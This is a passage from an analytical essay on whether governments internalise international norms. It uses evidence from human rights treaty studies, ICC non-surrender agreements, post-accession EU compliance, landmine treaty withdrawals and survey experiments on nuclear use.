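The equation does not establish the second half of that argument. It adds the effect of links to the effect of treaties, so the estimated effect of links is the same in a state that has ratified nothing. If activists get their leverage from treaties, links should matter more in states that have ratified them. Governments also decide how freely their citizens may join foreign organisations, and those that allow it may have been less repressive to begin with. Controlling for democracy deals with only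 part of this problem. The finding is consistent with the entrapment argument, which requires somebody able to hold a government to its words, but does not test that argument directly.

### Why torturers sign

Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) allows for more differences between governments. Sincere ratifiers value what the treaty requires and expect to comply. False negatives also value it but fail to ratify, for instance because the constitution requires a large legislative majority or the states of a federation object. Strategic ratifiers don't value the content but join because their neighbours have, hoping to escape criticism and guessing that any negative consequences will come later, perhaps under another government.

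False negatives are well-behaved states that have not ratified, and strategic ratifiers are badly behaved states that have. Both make a treaty look weaker than it is when ratifiers are compared with non-ratifiers. Simmons also classifies governments by what they expect when they sign, which is not quite the same as what they believe. A government that already avoids torture because it would hurt tourism could in practice count as sincere without having internalised the norm.

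Simmons used instrumental variables to separate the treaty's effect from the type of government that joins it. An instrumental variable affects conduct only by making ratification more or less likely, such as how hard the constitution makes it to ratify a treaty. If countries with easy procedures ratify more and then also torture less, the reduction can be attributed to the treaty. The weakness is that countries with different ratification procedures also tend to have different legal institutions, which might affect the police directly.

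Beth Simmons found that the Convention against Torture improved conduct mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies have little need of the treaty, and people in stable autocracies have no way to use it. In the countries in between, lawyers can cite it in court and protesters can organise around it. This domestic pressure can change a state's conduct even if its officials have not internalised the norm.

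Dictatorships are harder to interpret because those that torture more have been more likely to join the Convention against Torture. James Vreeland, in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), traces this to political parties. Where a dictator allows several parties, more people defy the regime and more are tortured, but the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as joining the convention. Where a dictator tolerates no opposition, few people defy the regime, so the police have fewer people to torture, and nobody is in a position to demand such a concession.

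In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue that dictators sign the convention and go on torturing to show their opponents that they intend to stay in power. The convention obliges its parties to prosecute or extradite torturers, so signing it puts a dictator at greater risk if he falls. Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the convention in 1988. Ten years later British police arrested him in London, and the House of Lords allowed extradition proceedings only for torture committed after the convention had come to bind Britain as well. As evidence for their theory, Hollyer and Rosendorff report that authoritarian signatories stay in office longer and face less opposition. But dictators who already felt secure may have been more willing to sign, which would produce the same pattern.

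So the same signature could be a concession to the opposition or a threat against it. Neither explanation involves thinking torture wrong.

### How a useless treaty can look effective

Statisticians call this problem a selection effect, which here means crediting a treaty with conduct that led states to join it. In a hypothetical world of 200 states, 100 governments oppose torture, and their police torture people in 20% of years. The other 100 governments are indifferent, and their police torture people in 60% of years. The treaty has no effect on anyone.

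| Who ratifies (invented figures) | Torture-years among ratifiers | Torture-years among others | How the treaty looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 opponents of torture and 30 indifferent governments | 31% | 51% | Cuts torture by 20 points |
| 30 opponents of torture and 80 indifferent governments | 49% | 29% | Raises torture by 20 points |

In general, the observed gap between states that ratified and states that did not equals the treaty's effect on those that ratified plus the gap that would have existed without the treaty. In this case the treaty has no effect, so the whole gap comes from selection. A researcher who knew each government's attitude could compare ratifiers and non-ratifiers with the same attitude and would find no difference, but the data don't include attitudes.

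Comparing each state with its own past does not always isolate a treaty's effect either. If a reformer wins an election, stops torture and then ratifies a treaty against it, conduct improves around the date of ratification, but the election caused both the improvement and the ratification.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found something like this in monetary law. The target was an article Simmons had published in 2000, not the later book. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement commits states that accept it to let money flow freely for trade and other current payments. Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27% less likely to restrict such payments, even after controlling for many observable differences.

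Von Stein showed that the raw gap between signatories and non-signatories overstates the treaty's effect, because much of the change came before signature. In data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26% of country-years and non-signatories in 76%. But beginning about four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. With other factors held constant, states about to sign behaved no differently from states that already had. The Fund encouraged members to remove their restrictions first and then urged them to sign, so signing partly certified what they had already done. In a model that allowed for unmeasured causes of both signing and conduct, such as a government's commitment to liberal economics, the legal obligation had little effect of its own.

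In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the form of the unmeasured causes, and they thought selection explained little of the difference between the two estimates. They put most weight on the first few years after a state lifts its restrictions, which they thought decided whether it would keep payments free.

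I find the general point about screening and constraining persuasive, but the four-year run-up could also be evidence that the treaty had some effect. If some governments lifted their restrictions in order to qualify, the prospect of signing had already changed their behaviour. Von Stein's evidence still shows that the raw 50-point gap is far too large to be the treaty's effect.

Selection makes a treaty's effect harder to measure, but it can help an observer judge what a government believes. In the first row of the invented table, 80 of the 110 ratifiers oppose torture, so learning that a state has ratified raises the chance that it opposes torture from 50% to 73%. Ratification is therefore a fairly good sign of a state's beliefs, even though the treaty changed nothing. In the second row, learning that a state has ratified lowers the chance to 27%. The difference depends on which states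 find it easy to join. The Fund checked members' restrictions before they signed, whereas nobody inspects a government's cells before it ratifies the Convention against Torture.

### Monitors who look harder

Selection affects which states ratify, but the human rights scores are also a problem. The staff who write the reports behind them have more sources than they did in the 1970s, visit more places and object to more kinds of treatment, so a police force that behaves the same way for thirty years will get worse scores.

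This matters more because states join treaties and rarely leave, so most country-years with ratification are recent, when monitors are stricter. In the invented figures below, a higher number means more abuse, and stricter monitors add 20 points to every state's score in the later period.

| Period | Share of states that have ratified | True abuse: ratifiers / others | Recorded abuse: ratifiers / others |
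|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 45 / 50 | 45 / 50 |
| Late | 80% | 35 / 40 | 55 / 60 |
| Both together | 50% | 37 / 48 | 53 / 52 |

Ratifiers score five points better than non-ratifiers in each period, on both measures. They look slightly worse when the periods are pooled, because most of the ratifiers' years fall under the stricter regime.

A similar problem may affect Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results, where much of the harm attributed to ratification seems to come from comparing later years with earlier ones. When they added a variable for the years after the Cold War, their treaty coefficient shrank from −0.069 to −0.043. When they allowed for differences between individual years, it fell to −0.034 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That last version also dropped the previous year's conduct from the equation, so the year adjustment may not explain the whole change.

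Both early studies considered whether the reporting might mislead them. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared State Department reports on a sample of 15 countries from three years before they ratified the torture convention, the year of ratification and three years after. They found no consistent increase in length or detail. Hathaway thought the reports were, if anything, gentler on countries that had just ratified. These are reasonable checks for a jump in attention at ratification, but they would not reveal a standard that rises slowly for every country over twenty years.

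Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, corrects for that slow rise and finds that ratification is associated with more respect for human rights, reversing the sign of the earlier result. The method estimates a government's true conduct, which nobody observes directly, from many imperfect records. It lets the standard behind the annual reports shift from year to year but holds fixed the standard behind records of mass killing, which historians revise as evidence turns up. The positive relationship held across several ways of measuring conduct and specifying the model.

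This does not settle the question of selection. The explanation in earlier work by the same scholar, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, is that either states that protect rights are more likely to ratify the torture convention or the convention has some effect, "or possibly both".

The correction also has critics. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and still got the same improving trend from Fariss's model. They argued that the trend came almost entirely from the records of mass killing, and they found no improvement when they let all the indicators count in a similar way. Fariss has defended the original model. The objection concerns treaties only indirectly, but it should worry anyone who uses these scores to study torture, since a decline in massacres is weak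 evidence about how police treat detainees.

Other reanalyses try to account for differences between states. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu used each government's full record of joining treaties to estimate its willingness to join them, much as political scientists place legislators on a scale by their votes. He then compared ratifiers with non-ratifiers that had been about equally willing. He found that the UN convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but that the Convention against Torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no clear effect. Chilton and Posner (2018) draw a parallel with research on income and democracy. Scholars found that richer countries were more democratic and concluded that wealth brings democracy, but the correlation disappeared after a simple change to the statistical model.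 Treaty researchers could make the same mistake. If a country has been moving towards gentler policing for a century, its conduct will probably improve after ratification whatever the treaty contains.

The earlier finding that ratifiers behave worse than comparable states seems to result mostly from changing standards and the unusual behaviour of dictatorships. Studies have not established that ratification generally improves conduct. The best-supported effects are limited and occur in countries where people can invoke a treaty in court or in protests.

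### From averages to a single government

These studies show that the gap between what states promise and what they do is large on average, and that ratification alone does little to close it. Knowing only that a government has ratified the Convention against Torture should hardly change an observer's estimate of what its police do. Domestic courts, opposition movements and foreign contacts seem to narrow the gap.

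Optional commitments are more informative. Hathaway suspects that the states that accepted Article 21 had better torture scores largely because states with better practices choose to accept it. This self-selection makes acceptance a useful sign. Article 22 of the convention lets individuals complain. Of the 45 countries that had accepted Article 21, 42 accepted Article 22 in the same year, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate pieces of evidence.

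Strong evidence that a state behaves well does not show that it believes in the norm. To learn about belief, researchers need cases where keeping a promise hurts the state's other interests, as in Judith Kelley's work on the International Criminal Court.

Averages also do not show who inside a state made the promise. Guatemala had ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties by 1992, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite it as a clear case of empty commitment because abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. The country had civilian presidents in those years, but the army was still fighting a civil war and took few orders from them. The data contain a treaty count and a repression score for each year, so they would look the same whether the civilians had signed in bad faith or had signed sincerely but could not control the soldiers.

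## Conduct when compliance becomes costly or rewards end

A government's motives are easier to see when its incentives change while the norm stays the same. If a lender stops paying for prison reform, a government that reformed its prisons for the money should lose interest, while one that abhors torture should continue. A new penalty for compliance has a similar effect, as when a powerful ally threatens to cut aid to countries that obey a rule.

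The size of the change in costs or rewards matters. In the invented figures below, foreign rewards for complying are worth 10 and complying costs 6. An internaliser also values keeping to the norm at 20, while a performer values it at 0.

| Situation | Reward | Cost | Performer's net gain | Internaliser's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Cost rises a little | 10 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
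| Reward ends | 0 | 6 | −6 | 14 |
| Cost rises a lot | 10 | 25 | −15 | 5 |
| Extreme threat | 10 | 60 | −50 | −30 |

The two governments behave differently when the reward ends or when the cost of complying rises to 25. Both still comply at a cost of 9, and both stop at 60. Hurd would object to weighing an internalised norm against interests, but even people who take a norm for granted may reconsider it if following it threatens their survival.

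A state that complies only for show may also carry on after the reward ends because stopping would leave it worse off. If repealing laws, dismissing staff and fighting court cases would cost it 8 in total, it does better to keep complying at a loss of 6. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, distinguishes the costs of joining an agreement, which can screen out insincere governments, from the costs of breaking it, which can give even an insincere government a reason to comply. A researcher therefore has to check what breaking the norm would have cost before treating continued compliance as a sign of belief.

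### Refusing the United States

Members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) promise to hand over people the Court wants to try for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member and feared that the Court would prosecute American soldiers. In 2002 it began asking other governments, whether or not they belonged to the Court, to promise not to surrender Americans to it. Under a US law passed that year, members that refused risked losing military aid, and in July 2003 the United States suspended aid to about 35 countries. About a hundred governments eventually signed, and more than fifty publicly refused.

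Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some states signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, while others refused. The United States approached both members and non-members of the Court, so researchers can compare how governments with and without a prior commitment responded to the same demand. Kelley found that American power and the threat of sanctions explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused stressed the Court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had to keep their commitment. Kelley concludes that states' preferences are partly normative and that treaties constrain states as well as screening them, which supports Simmons and Hopkins in their dispute with von Stein.

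Governments' public reasons alone would be weak evidence, but some of these governments also lost aid. The amounts varied greatly, and the law exempted NATO members and several other allies, so a refusal from Norway is much weaker evidence than one from Kenya. Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton (2010) explain the same decisions by how vulnerable each country was to American economic sanctions. They also warn of selection bias in studies of whether sanctions work. A government that gives in to a threat is never sanctioned, so a study of sanctioned countries alone would include only cases where the threat had failed.

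Refusal could also bring a reward. In September 2002 the European Union's governments declared that the agreements, as the United States had drafted them, would breach members' obligations to the Court, and they pressed countries hoping to join the Union not to sign. Romania, which had signed in August, did not ratify its agreement. A candidate that refused could lose some American aid but protect its prospect of European membership, which was worth much more. Other governments were angry about the invasion of Iraq and may have found refusal satisfying.

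Washington also argued that the Court's own statute allowed such agreements, so a government could sign one and sincerely believe it was keeping its promise. Kelley gives good evidence that commitment mattered to some governments, but we cannot identify all of them from the list of those that refused.

### When a wanted leader visits

Some of the same countries later faced pressure from the other direction. In 2009 the Court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and the African Union told its members not to help arrest him. Kenya and South Africa had both lost aid for refusing the American agreement, but Kenya hosted al-Bashir in 2010 and South Africa did so in 2015. Botswana had signed the American agreement in 2003, yet it criticised Kenya for the visit and said it would arrest al-Bashir itself.

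Kenya therefore ranks above Botswana in support for the Court when judged by resistance to Washington, but below it when judged by resistance to the African Union. Kenya had the same president, Mwai Kibaki, on both occasions. The simplest explanation is that each government gave way to the audience it minded more, as Krasner would expect. A single costly refusal is thus weaker evidence of internalisation than it looks, unless the government also refuses when the pressure comes from its friends.

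Domestic courts made a difference. As al-Bashir's visit to South Africa ended, a court in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country, but the government let him fly out from a military air base. Khamala argues that injunctions obtained by campaigners nonetheless restricted his later travel. In 2023, South Africa was due to host a summit after the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. An opposition party sued to force the government to arrest him if he came, and he stayed away. This is some evidence of the legal internalisation that Koh described, but not that ministers had changed their views, since they had spent months looking for a way to avoid having to arrest him.

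Mongolia received Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him. It lies between Russia and China and gets nearly all its fuel from Russia, so an arrest could have been ruinous. The Court's judges found Mongolia in breach and referred it to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body. Askarisirchi (2025) calls the Assembly's role in enforcement largely performative, because its resolutions are not binding and do little to make states surrender suspects. Given the risk of arresting Putin and the near absence of a penalty for not doing so, even a Mongolian government that sincerely supported the Court might have let him leave.

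Hungary has less of an excuse, because it could have complied simply by not inviting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the Court also wanted. Viktor Orbán's government welcomed him in April 2025 and announced on the day he arrived that it would leave the Court. The statute requires a year's notice, during which a state must still cooperate. Other members have applied the rules unevenly. After the warrant for Putin, the French foreign ministry said that nobody should escape justice, whatever their status. In November 2024 it said that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was not a member of the Court, although Russia is not a member either.

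Compliance can be equally misleading evidence of whether a state has internalised a norm. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, after its prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. In March 2025 the police arrested Duterte on the Court's warrant and flew him to The Hague. By then his family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who therefore had a political reason to cooperate.

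In September 2025 the military governments of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court too. Mali and Niger had both refused the American non-surrender agreement in the 2000s. The civilian governments that refused may well have been sincere, but soldiers had since overthrown their successors.

### After joining the European Union

The European Union's 2004 enlargement is a test of what happens when a reward ends. Eight post-communist countries joined that May, after years of bringing their laws into line with EU rules. Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier had explained this alignment mainly by conditionality, the practice of making membership depend on compliance. On their account, candidates adopted EU rules when the promise of membership was credible and its benefits outweighed the drawbacks of compliance at home. Kelley had similarly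 concluded in *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004) that international organisations seldom persuaded states to change their laws on ethnic minorities without the promise of membership.

Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer withhold membership, and its remaining penalties are weaker or harder to impose. Sedelmeier (2009) gives other reasons why theorists expected compliance to fall. The new members had not helped write the rules, so they had no chance to make them less burdensome, and they had needed to build from scratch the offices that apply EU law.

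The expected fall in compliance did not appear in the early records. *After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) found that in their first four years of membership, virtually all the new members broke EU law less often than virtually all the old ones. Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) found that newcomers complied better than existing members in three of four rounds of enlargement. The exception was the southern enlargement of the 1980s (Greece, Spain and Portugal), after which violations increased substantially.

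These studies use infringement records, which list the cases where the European Commission accused a member of breaking EU law. The Commission can easily see that a country has missed the deadline for passing a law, but it often relies on complaints to learn that inspectors never visit the factories. The records are therefore better evidence of failures to pass laws than of failures to enforce them. In *Capitalist diversity and compliance*, Ademmer (2018) summarises the research as showing that Central and Eastern European members do well at writing EU rules into national law but struggle to implement them. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib found the same when they followed three labour directives in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which they placed in a "world of dead letters". They also placed Ireland and Italy there, so the problem is not limited to countries that joined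 under conditionality.

The new members' continued compliance needs explaining, even if it was only on paper. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after conditionality*, suggests that candidates created specialised administrative units to implement EU law, and that these helped to keep compliance high after accession. The units remained in place, with trained staff and a schedule of deadlines. This would be lock-in, which does not require ministers to believe in the rules. Some of the staff may have come to take for granted the duty to pass EU directives on time, which counts as internalisation, but of a fairly narrow norm.

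Norms about courts and political power have lasted less well. Candidates had to show stable democratic institutions, but the Union had few ways to enforce this after accession. Orbán's government won a two-thirds majority in Hungary in 2010 and wrote a new constitution. It also cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The Commission challenged the cut as age discrimination under a directive on equal treatment at work, and won in the EU's Court of Justice in 2012. Hungary changed the law and offered the judges compensation or a return to the bench, but many never regained their senior posts because others now held them. The government had complied with the directive but kept much of what it had gained by breaking the broader norm.

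In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the Constitutional Tribunal after winning power in 2015, then tried to force out senior Supreme Court judges by lowering their retirement age, as Hungary had done with its judges. The government reversed the cut in 2018 after the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to, but was slower to give up a disciplinary system for judges, even when the court fined Poland a million euros a day in 2021. The EU also withheld money from both Poland and Hungary, and each government changed some laws to get it. Changing their conduct in response to payments suggests that these governments had not internalised the norm of judicial independence, although they could reply that they accepted the principle and disputed the EU's interpretation of it.

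It is less clear whether the same people had complied only for show before accession. Orbán was prime minister for much of Hungary's membership talks, from 1998 to 2002, and may have accepted the Union's conditions only to get in, but he may also have changed his mind. Poland's accession negotiators belonged to a rival party, so Law and Justice's breach of the norm in 2016 is little evidence of whether those negotiators believed in it in 2002. Many Polish judges kept applying European law at the risk of discipline, which is good evidence that the judges believed in the norm. In *Rethinking Conditionality*, Guasti notes that conditionality had different results across the region even in similar settings, and attributes much of the difference to domestic conditions.

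### Leaving the landmine ban

The burden of complying rose far more sharply in the landmine case. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and Russia never joined. On 18 March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. Ukrinform's *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention* reported their statement that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they ratified the treaty. Finland followed two weeks later. Its defence minister had already cited Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine as a reason to reconsider mines.

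| State | Became a party | Parliamentary vote to leave (for / against) | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 / 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 / 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 / 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 / 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 / 15 | 20 February 2026 |

According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, no other humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost so many members.

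Some evidence suggests that parts of these governments never held the norm. None of the five joined the treaty early. JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) notes that Poland had long-standing reservations and ratified fifteen years after the treaty opened for signature. Calibre Defence quotes the Finnish politician Jussi Niinistö, who in 2014 called his country's accession "a strategic mistake devoid of military and economic justifications". The near-unanimous votes also suggest that few legislators thought mines so wrong that no threat could justify them.

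But the five states kept to the treaty for years when it was inconvenient. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining, and Poland had destroyed most of a similar stockpile before it ratified. Niinistö himself became defence minister in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea, and Finland stayed in the treaty throughout his four years in office. A party in Lithuania and another in Estonia proposed leaving in 2022, but neither succeeded. This looks more like a norm that mattered somewhat until fear of invasion outweighed it, although a state complying only for show could also have stayed because of the cost of rebuilding stockpiles and the likely disapproval of allies.

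Simmons points out that breaking a treaty gives others information about a state's attitude towards that particular rule and towards law in general. A government that wanted mines could have stayed in the treaty and made them secretly. The five states instead gave notice, explained themselves and waited six months, which suggests that they took the law of treaties seriously, whatever they thought of mines. Leaving openly also has practical advantages, since an army cannot easily train with a weapon it has to hide, and announcing mines may deter an invader. The procedure alone therefore can't show whether a state once held the norm against mines and found it outweighed.

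Leaving a treaty under threat of invasion reveals little about whether a state had internalised its ban. Suppose that 30% of members had internalised the ban, and that 70% of those states and 95% of the rest would leave if threatened. A state's departure would then lower the probability that it had internalised the ban only from 30% to 24%, whereas staying would raise it to 72%.

Norway comes closest to that second case. It borders Russia too, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and far from its main cities, so staying was easier for Norway than it would have been for Lithuania. Leaving would also have been more embarrassing, because Norway had hosted the conference that adopted the treaty. Outside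 government, Stohl described widespread criticism and outrage at the plans in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* and called them an erosion of a thirty-year-old norm.

Ukraine, already under attack by Russia, announced in June 2025 that it too would leave. Under the treaty, however, a withdrawing state that is in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends remains a party until the conflict is over. Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, and several members objected that the treaty does not permit suspension. Ukraine had no lawful way out while at war, although its breach of procedure makes it look worse than Finland. Its decision gives almost no evidence about whether Ukrainian officials were sincere when they ratified the treaty in 2005.

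A state's conduct after withdrawing from the mine ban treaty may be better evidence than the withdrawal itself. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, has asked the departing states to keep to the treaty's norms as non-members. A state that still thinks mines are wrong but necessary should map its minefields, keep stocks small, refuse to export and rejoin if the threat recedes. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. A government that expected an attack would do this whether or not it had internalised the norm, but exporting the mines to countries that face no such threat would be much harder to reconcile with internalisation.

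## Surveys and experiments on leaders and publics

The war in Ukraine, Finland's entry into NATO and its neighbours' departures from the landmine treaty could all have contributed to Finland's 2025 decision to leave the treaty. Researchers can't replay those events with only one factor changed, but they can change one detail of a story in a survey experiment. They write versions that differ only in that detail and randomly assign each respondent one to read. The groups should then be alike on average in age, party and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference.

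Researchers could ask legislators whether their country should arrest a visiting leader wanted by an international court. They could vary the drawbacks of an arrest, the audience or the law.

| Detail varied | One group reads | The other group reads | What to expect from believers in the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Arrest would cost the country nothing | An ally would cut aid | Support falls only a little |
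| Audience | The visit is public | The visit is secret and will stay secret | Support stays the same |
| Legal status | A treaty requires the arrest | The country has joined no such treaty | Support falls among those who value keeping promises, but not among those who simply want war criminals tried |

If 70% of the legislators who read the public version support arrest, and 50% of those who read the secret version do, then about 20% of legislators would support it only in public (assuming nobody would support it only in secret). The researchers cannot tell which legislators these are, because each legislator read only one version.

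### German politicians and international law

Bayram (2017), in *Due Deference*, asked why some politicians feel obliged to obey international law and others do not. Bayram surveyed German politicians, included two experiments on compliance in the survey, and measured the politicians' cosmopolitanism (roughly, how far they identify with humanity as a whole). Highly cosmopolitan politicians felt a legal obligation that led them to favour compliance for reasons beyond self-interest, while those who scored low felt no such obligation. A separate experiment on a convenience sample gave similar results.

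Politicians in the same country can differ in which of Hurd's motives they act on, legitimacy or self-interest. That makes it risky to say that Germany has internalised respect for international law, since an election could bring politicians with a different motive into office.

Bayram could randomise the situations that politicians read about, but not their identities. Cosmopolitan politicians probably also differ from the others in party and education, and those who have just called themselves citizens of the world may feel they should sound respectful of treaties a page later. The study is therefore better evidence that identity and obligation are correlated than that one causes the other.

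### Whether Americans would use the bomb

Most experiments on deeply held norms concern nuclear weapons. If Americans had absorbed the taboo that Tannenwald found in the archives, they would refuse a nuclear strike even when it would work better than a conventional one. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Their respondents read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, nearly two fifths did, and at 45% about half did.

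Press, Sagan and Valentino found that four fifths of survey respondents avoided a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to stop a terrorist bomb. About half still avoided it when that halved the chance of success. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and cares mainly about military utility. But if respondents had seen no difference between the weapons, they should have split evenly when the odds were equal. Most seem to have had some aversion, which many would give up for better odds.

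*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 survey of Americans about a hypothetical war. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either invade, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to end the war. Sixty percent of respondents said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million civilians. A little under half preferred the strike when they had to choose for themselves, so some of the 60% were probably willing to back a president's decision without preferring it. An even larger share approved of conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. Whatever this implies about nuclear weapons, it suggests that the norm against targeting civilians is weak.

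Ordinary polls had suggested something very different. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85% at the time to 46% in 2015. Respondents were judging a past decision and did not have to choose between the bomb and an invasion that would risk soldiers' lives, which made it easy to disapprove.

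In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) varied the projected loss of American troops in the Iran story. In autumn 2024 they gave versions of the story to 2,957 American adults, who were paid volunteers on an online platform. The projected loss ranged from 100 to 40,000 troops, and one version gave no figure.

| Expected American deaths if the war goes on | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
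|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

If higher expected troop deaths never make anyone less willing to strike, the first column divides the public into three groups. About 14% would use the bomb without any figure for troop deaths, half would refuse even to save 40,000 soldiers, and the remaining 36% would use it once expected deaths reached some number up to 40,000. Slovic and colleagues take this kind of rise in support as evidence against a prohibition strong enough to call a taboo. That seems right for the public as a whole, but it leaves open whether the half who refused were following a taboo. Some of them were certainly considering how many people the strike would kill, since fewer respondents chose the larger strike. Respondents who endorsed at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were also almost five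 times as likely to choose a strike as those who endorsed none or one.

### The critics' replications

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated one of Sagan and Valentino's questions with variations and concluded, more hopefully, that most Americans would probably oppose targeting civilians in real life. They report in their summary for OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* that 80% of respondents knew that targeting civilians is a war crime. Of those who knew, 45% chose to bomb the city, compared with 72% of those who did not know.

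Carpenter and Montgomery take this gap as a sign that law restrains people. It may be, but knowledge of the law was not randomly assigned, and people who know the laws of war may already be better educated or more troubled by war. By these figures, about half of all respondents chose the strike (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 72% = 50%). About 80% also agreed, somewhat or strongly, that targeting civilians is "always wrong". If these figures describe the same respondents, at least 30% called it always wrong and still chose to do it in the same questionnaire. A government that did this would look like a ritualist, but these respondents may not have meant "always" literally.

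The critics also object to the method. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen suggest that such surveys may change respondents' understanding of the norm, since a story in which the president calmly weighs a massacre implies that the massacre is a lawful option. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that invented scenarios leave out real politics, so they built an experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election, when respondents already had a candidate and a party to defend.

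Researchers can also test for a norm by asking people to judge someone else's breach of it. Schwartz (2024) did this in the United States and India, randomly varying which country used nuclear weapons in scenarios such as a war with Iran. Schwartz reported in the online magazine Lawfare that support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country. We would expect people who hold a norm to object when others break it, so this is further evidence that many members of the public do not hold a norm against using nuclear weapons. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation.

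### Legislators and officials

Voters do not order nuclear strikes, so researchers also survey politicians. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, gave British citizens and MPs the same hypothetical scenario and found MPs substantially less willing to support nuclear or chemical strikes. The gap may suggest that elites have internalised the norm, but Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, offers another explanation. Most citizens rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them, whereas politicians who know more about fallout and escalation may hold back for practical reasons.

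A 2025 experiment bears more directly on motive because it varied how much public support participants were told there was for a nuclear strike. Smetana, Vranka and colleagues conducted it with British parliamentarians and with government employees in Britain and the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), public support made participants significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country. It also affected whether they thought their leaders would order a strike.

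Polls should not have swayed an official who thought nuclear use was simply wrong. So at least part of the restraint among these elites depends on public opinion, which fits social influence better than persuasion. But following the voters could also be a norm that a member of parliament sincerely holds.

Elites are not more principled than citizens on every subject. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* describes four experiments by Tobias Risse and Christoph Steinert on citizens and parliamentarians in Britain and Germany. Support for arms exports fell when the buyer abused human rights and rose when the seller benefited, but politicians and citizens weighed ethics against advantage in much the same way. If politicians were more restrained about nuclear weapons because they took ethics more seriously in general,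 some gap should have appeared here too. Its absence gives Logan's explanation a little more support.

### What players said in wargames

Wargames come closer to real decisions than questionnaires do, because senior people argue with one another over several days. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of 26 games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players usually held back from nuclear weapons, and Pauly recorded the reasons they gave. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises the count:

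| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
| Little military use | 9 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |
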